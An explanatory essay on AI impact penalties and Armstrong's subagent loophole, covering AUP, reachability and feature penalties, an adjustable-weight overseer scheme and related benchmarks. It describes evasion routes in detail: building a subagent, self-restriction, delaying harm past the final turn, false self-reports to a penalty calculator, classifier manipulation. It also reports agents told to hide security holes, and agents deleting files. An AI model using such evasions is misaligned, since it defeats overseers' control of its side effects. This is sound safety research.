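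The two descriptions have nearly the same structure, and the robot behaves identically under both, blocking its own way south and then walking past the red button. A designer who required the penalty to depend only on states could therefore meet that requirement just by changing the notation. Armstrong concludes that maximising a reward function doesn't guarantee time-consistency in practice.

Some penalties are still more vulnerable than others. In either notation, blocking the southward move gains the robot something under AUP but nothing under twenty billion questions, provided that none of the latter's variables records the block. No formal rule about actions and states can settle whether a penalty changes when the agent disables one of its own abilities, so a designer would have to check.

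In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah wrote that an impact measure such as AUP depends on what the agent could have done otherwise, so the agent has an incentive to change those alternatives. He added that AUP produces a reward function that depends only on the current state and action, which normally makes an agent time-consistent. Armstrong's example avoids this result by treating the block as something outside the environment that still affects the penalty. If designers model the block as part of the environment, the agent's reward depends on a variable that records whether the block is in place. Intuitively, designers don't want to reward an agent for having its options restricted.

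### Whether to ignore the restriction

A reader of *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* questioned whether any such block has no cost. The reader argued that if an agent can break its own legs and the designers' model omits this action, the model is wrong, which is a separate problem from a badly chosen reward. The objection applies to the zero cost in Armstrong's example, but a modest cost would only reduce the robot's gain, which is 0.126 with the crude block and 0.336 with the finer restriction.

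The same reader suggested that the answer depends on who calculates the penalty. If something outside the agent does, it could keep calculating the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. The robot would then incur the usual penalties for walking past the red button, and the block would be useless. If the agent calculates its own penalty, it could probably find ways to tamper with the result.

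An outside calculator that accounts for restrictions on the agent has to get information about them, and the reader saw a danger in this. An agent able to report "I can no longer go south" might also be able to report "I will always follow the policy with the lowest penalty that achieves my goal." If the calculator accepted this as true, it would leave every heavily penalised action out of its calculations, and the agent would avoid the penalty just by saying so.

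Ignoring all restrictions is a problem too, because AUP is supposed to penalise real losses of ability, such as when a robot breaks its legs and can no longer reach things. The calculator would also have to recognise restrictions in any form. Instead of locking its own movement, a robot could push a crate into the passage that leads south. This would have the same effect on its options, but moving the crate is an ordinary change to the world, which an impact measure is meant to count.

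### When self-restriction is welcome

Turner agreed that the example pointed to a key problem. He thought that solving it without bringing back interference and offsetting would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents. But he also thought designers sometimes want an agent to limit itself. If achieving the main goal would also make an agent better at an auxiliary goal, the agent will give up a little reward to restrict its later abilities. It might gain power in a narrow, specialised form instead of in general. For example, a factory robot might build a machine that can only make paperclips, although a general-purpose one would be slightly faster.

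The robot that can't go south may likewise be safer than one that can, if the red button itself is the danger. Such a restriction is a problem when the red button stands for something else, as it did for the power to teleport in *Appendix*. Suppose A restricts itself in that corridor so that it always needs exactly three turns to reach the red button, as it did at the start. Its attainable utility stays at 0.729Ω wherever it goes, so it can walk to a glowing square and teleport to the blue button without a penalty. It arrives on the third turn and earns 0.729, compared with 0.430 if it builds a subagent first. A has given up only the ability to reach the red button quickly, and it can still teleport anywhere else.

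## Side-effect penalties after the subagent result, 2020–2026

Whether a subagent can defeat a penalty depends mainly on the penalty's baseline and on whether the penalty refers to the agent's own abilities. Later designs changed both, usually for reasons unrelated to subagents. The 2021 survey by Lindner and colleagues organised the field's difficulties around the baseline, the measure of change and the penalty's weight.

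### Future tasks

Krakovna and several colleagues proposed the future-tasks penalty in 2020. It assumes that the agent's owners will give it another task later, which nobody knows yet. A robot that has broken a vase can't do any later task that needs the vase. In the version that Naiff and Goel describe, each possible future task is to reach one particular state x. If the agent needs N steps to get there from the actual state and would need N′ steps from the baseline state, the penalty is

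D = 1 − (c/|S|) Σₓ E[γ^max(N, N′)]

where c is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. Only the larger of N and N′ counts, so the agent gets no credit for reaching a state sooner than it could have from the baseline. Without this limit, the robot in the restaurant would have a reason to keep the customer's sushi, in case a later task needed it.

In the earlier example with two vases, the sum is 3.61 if the robot does nothing and 1.71 if it breaks vase A. The difference, 1.9, equals the total loss under relative reachability. Naiff and Goel note that the two penalties are equivalent when nothing in the world is random.

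Armstrong's result for relative reachability therefore carries over. With a fixed baseline, an agent and its subagent together can't lose abilities without a penalty, but nothing stops them from gaining more.

Naiff and Goel judge that subagents do not directly break reachability measures, but they see an indirect danger. A subagent can make the agent more powerful, and a powerful agent can do great damage while keeping the ability to reverse it. Suppose the robot has an obedient subagent that can rebuild a vase in two turns. After the robot breaks vase A, the loss for the state with both vases intact is only 0.19 instead of 1. The penalty depends on whether the robot could order the repair, so vase A may stay broken. A robot could achieve the same low penalty without building anything, and Naiff and Goel add that an agent might persuade a person to do its bidding.

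### Deciding which features to preserve

A penalty on features of the world avoids this problem because it isn't defined in terms of the agent's abilities. Naiff and Goel describe one that Charlie Griffin and colleagues proposed in 2022. It uses the distance between the features of the actual state and those of the baseline. The agent's penalty on each turn is γ times the new distance, minus the old distance. Moving away from the baseline incurs a penalty and moving back earns a credit. Over an episode of T turns that starts at the baseline, everything cancels except γᵀ times the final distance.

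This penalty ignores temporary changes. A subagent could take control of a city's power grid for most of the episode and hand it back before the end, and the total penalty would be zero. Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested using the largest gap at any moment to prevent this. Effects that begin after the last turn don't count either, so a subagent could also avoid the penalty by delaying its effects until then.

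Someone still has to choose the features, and Armstrong's work moved towards this question. He came to think an agent has to learn from people which features to preserve. He also studied what he called model splintering, in which a concept that fits an agent's current model of the world stops fitting once the model improves. He later worked on concept extrapolation, extending a concept to new situations in the way people would want.

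Naiff and Goel apply the idea to impact itself. As an agent learns more about the world, its notion of "low impact" might stop matching anyone's intuition. They suggest letting people rate the impact of an AI's actions and training a separate classifier on the ratings. If people disagree, designers could count an action as impactful whenever anyone considers it so. Mistakes in that direction would make the AI less useful but not less safe. A classifier that judges effects on the world would also cover a subagent's effects, if it can detect them. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent may instead learn to manipulate the classifier.

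### A weight that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, keeps the form of AUP but replaces its Q-values and its fixed weight. At each step, the main agent proposes several actions and scores each one with U(s, a). One of them is a cautious baseline action a₀, such as declining to act. A group of overseers then scores the same actions. An overseer can be a smaller language model or any other program that outputs a number. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i, the penalty is

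Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

and the system takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a). If a₀ ties with another action, it takes a₀. As in AUP, the bars mean that a difference in either direction counts, so an action also incurs a penalty if the overseers consider it better than the baseline.

After the action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise. It then changes the weight to

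λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore offsets nineteen harmless ones.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the system always chooses a₀. The proof is short. Every loss above the target pushes λ up, so a high average loss requires a high λ. But once λ reaches λ̄, the system only takes the baseline action, which they assume to be harmless, and λ falls again. It can therefore never exceed λ̄ by more than one step. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the limit is 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an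 adversary chooses.

### Applying the guarantee to a subagent

Lower λ̄ requires large penalties, and the proof assumes that Δ is greater than 0 for every action except the baseline. Armstrong's construction violates this assumption. If the overseers' scores are Q-values for auxiliary rewards, as in original AUP, building the subagent has a Δ of 0, so no value of λ deters the agent from building it.

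A positive Δ may still be too small to help in time. Suppose the subagent is worth 0.5 more to the agent than the baseline action, and the overseers' scores differ by a total of only 0.01. The system will prefer the baseline only when λ reaches 50. With the values of α and η above, it would take 176 consecutive harmful actions for λ to rise from 0 to 50.

The other vulnerable assumption is that the baseline action is always harmless. This may be true until the agent builds a subagent. After that, the subagent can do harm while the agent declines to act, and raising λ only makes the agent decline more often. The guarantee also limits only the average rate of harmful actions. At α = 0.05, a system can meet its target with fifty harmful actions in 1,000 steps, and one of them could be launching a subagent that nobody can stop. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely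 rare catastrophes.

However, they don't require Q-values. An overseer that reads code could notice that a proposed program starts an independent agent, and would then score it differently from the baseline even if the main agent's abilities stayed the same. The protection depends on how well the overseers recognise what the code does.

### How well the overseers did

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real bug reports. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem, one each with a small, medium and large number of turns. With 50% probability, the agent also received secret instructions to hide a security hole in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was the baseline. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, rated every patch from 1 to 10 after seeing it alongside four random files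 from the project. The agent's own score for a patch rose with the number of turns spent on it.

For comparison, the last column below gives the share of problems a system would solve if it ignored the overseers and chose at random between the most and least thorough patches, with the odds set so that it used the same share of sabotaged patches. These values are calculated from the published figures.

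| Setting | Sabotaged patches used | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The system stayed close to its targets, as the theory predicts. But it solved at most 1.2 percentage points more of the problems than random choice would have, or about four out of 300. Most of the safety therefore came from using the thorough patch less often rather than from recognising sabotage. If overseers have this much trouble spotting a hidden security hole, they could also struggle to spot a carefully disguised subagent.

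The automatic adjustment has a clear advantage when conditions change. When the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through a run, the system with a 5% target used sabotaged patches in 6.1% of cases. A majority vote among the overseers, with a threshold that also adjusted over time, let through 18.2%.

A second test used text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices such as deception and theft. In one game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. In another, violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2% and the reward from 435 to 332. The setup helped the system considerably, because its baseline in each situation was the action with the fewest violations according to the same labels that determined its loss.

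Overman and Bayati also compared their method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Under both methods, the agent harmed animals on about 22.5% to 23% of steps, but its reward was 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. Results with the adjustable weight also varied much less between runs. The agent could only move or stay still, so the comparison doesn't cover subagents.

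### Agents that create agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes the creation of other agents in the theory itself. The agent can act immediately, ask for approval and wait, or switch itself off. Its reward is a weighted sum of five terms covering, in descending order of weight, deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that the agent never gives up a safety term for a better result on the task.

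Nayebi presents the impact term as an extension of AUP, but it doesn't measure attainable utility. Designers choose k features of the world, u₁ to uₖ, each with a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is

D = (1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

where b is what the agent believes about the world before its move and b′ is what it believes afterwards. This compares expected facts about the world, as twenty billion questions does, and not what the agent could achieve if it tried.

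The stepwise baseline let Armstrong's agent avoid the penalty by doing nothing while its subagent acted. Nayebi prevents this by assuming that doing nothing would leave the world unchanged, so the agent is still penalized if its subagent changes one of the features while it waits. But the agent is also penalized if a customer eats a dish of sushi, which again gives it an incentive to interfere. It would at least ask before taking the dish, since deference has a higher weight.

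The off-switch feature is different because it concerns the agent's own switch. An agent could keep that switch working while its subagent had none. Nayebi excludes this case by definition. The agent creates others through a special action called "spawn", and every agent created this way inherits all five terms. This rule makes sense for software that can start new processes only through one controlled channel. But Armstrong's robot builds its subagent from nearby parts, with the same arms it uses for everything else. The rule would have to cover such ordinary actions, and designers would again need to recognise a subagent.

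The guarantee for tasks with several rounds is also very narrow, because it can hold only when the discount factor γ is below 0.1. It requires three safety margins to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by the largest possible task reward. One of these margins is always smaller than w, the weight on the impact term. But the other conditions require the three higher weights to exceed w, and the highest to exceed 1.5w, so M is more than 4.5w. The conditions can therefore all hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/9, which gives the limit of 0.1. Such an agent values a reward two turns away at less than a hundredth of an immediate one, so it would have little reason to build a subagent, since the benefits come later.

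Another problem is that a real agent would have to learn the five terms from data, which would introduce errors. Over ten rounds, the bound on the probability of failure multiplies these errors by more than a billion.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate the rules. For any computer program, one can design an agent that misbehaves only if the program eventually stops, and no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, but a subagent instructed to wait until after the last step would pass, just as it would evade a rollout that ends too soon.

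### Side effects in language-model agents

Research on today's agents mostly measures side effects or forbids particular actions, rather than using an impact measure in Armstrong's sense. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies coding agents that complete a harmless task but also delete unrelated files, weaken access controls or corrupt data. It calls this "harmful success", because users who see the finished task may assume nothing went wrong. *Task Success Is Not Enough* requires each test to specify which objects and fields the agent may change and whether it may notify anyone. These boundaries are much narrower than a general measure of change, but someone has to write them for every task.

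*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 42% of them, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent corrupted a settings file during an installation and then deleted it. The study concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to the file system. A penalty that relies on the agent's own predictions would therefore miss any damage the agent doesn't foresee.

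Some external systems block an agent's risky actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions POLAR, which stops an agent from taking actions that are hard to reverse, and Progent, which gives each action only the permissions it needs. POLAR resembles a reachability penalty with infinite weight. Starting a helper is easy to reverse at the time, so a guard that checked only the parent agent's actions might allow it and miss what the helper did next. A guard on the files themselves would cover both agents.

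Others put the penalty into training. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for the result and penalises it for breaking rules along the way, such as changing something before reading it. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, nearly all runs broke no rules, and success rates stayed high. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth, although the small model tested rarely completed the task with or without it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* found that feedback can work as well as a penalty. Agents that learned exactly which of their changes had broken another team's tests could keep granting favours in safer ways.

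Training an agent with a penalty may not produce the kind of agent Armstrong had in mind. Turner came to reject the assumption that a reward function is an agent's goal. He argued that reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training, but the trained agent doesn't necessarily try to obtain it. An agent trained on R0 − ωD might acquire careful habits without searching for a plan that makes D small, and such an agent would not look for a subagent loophole. But it might also disregard D in situations its training didn't cover. This argument applies less to Overman and Bayati's system, which explicitly picks the action with the highest score at every step.

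Deployed agents now routinely start other agents. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) treats this as an ordinary design choice and finds that it tends to help when the parts of a task are loosely connected. Damage done by a subagent is an example of Armstrong's loophole only if the parent agent was under an impact penalty that failed to count that damage.

No one appears to have published an experiment in which a running agent had both an AUP-style penalty and the means to build another agent. No one seems to have published results from a working version of Armstrong's own gridworlds either. The calculated penalties in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* show that the loophole exists in those worlds, but not whether an agent that learns by trial and error would find it. In 2023, Naiff and Goel still listed how a language model might get round an impact measure as a topic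 for future research.

### Would a working penalty help?

Some researchers doubted that even a penalty without loopholes would help much. One grant-maker recommended funding Turner's work but expected impact measures to contribute little to the core problems of AI alignment. Turner himself collected reasons for pessimism. A penalty takes time to develop and computing power to run, and training takes longer if designers start with a high penalty weight and lower it gradually. Competition would tempt designers to skip the penalty. Safety could also require every developer to use it, since one that set the weight too low could still cause a catastrophe.

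The software test above gives some idea of how much a penalty reduces performance. With a 5% target, the system solved about half as many problems as it did without a penalty. A company could hardly accept this if its competitors did not. But the test was unusually hostile, since half of the best patches came from an agent told to sabotage them.

Christiano questioned the purpose of low impact. He expected AI to make the world change faster and faster, until people depended on it to achieve anything and could no longer choose their own direction. They would want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and build safer AI, all of which should have large effects. He asked in what sense the terrible outcomes would involve more impact than the good ones. He thought low impact would be useful if everyone had agreed not to transform the world with AI and only needed to avoid doing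 so by accident, but he considered this quite unlikely.

Turner conceded that, at least for the time being, a low-impact AI couldn't do anything really ambitious. He valued the research more for its explanations, especially of when and why agents seek power. The theorem he and his colleagues published in 2021 partly supports this view, though understanding why agents seek power doesn't by itself prevent them from seeking it. Another supporter argued that impact measures isolate the problem of avoiding catastrophe, and that researchers could make visible progress on that problem.

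When Turner completed his series of posts on impact in 2020, he gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for agents below human level across a very wide range of real tasks, but only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. This difference matters for Christiano's objection, which concerns AI that has to change the world for the better. An agent that updates a calendar or fixes a bug doesn't have to do that, so a penalty on its side effects can be useful without offering a path to a good future.
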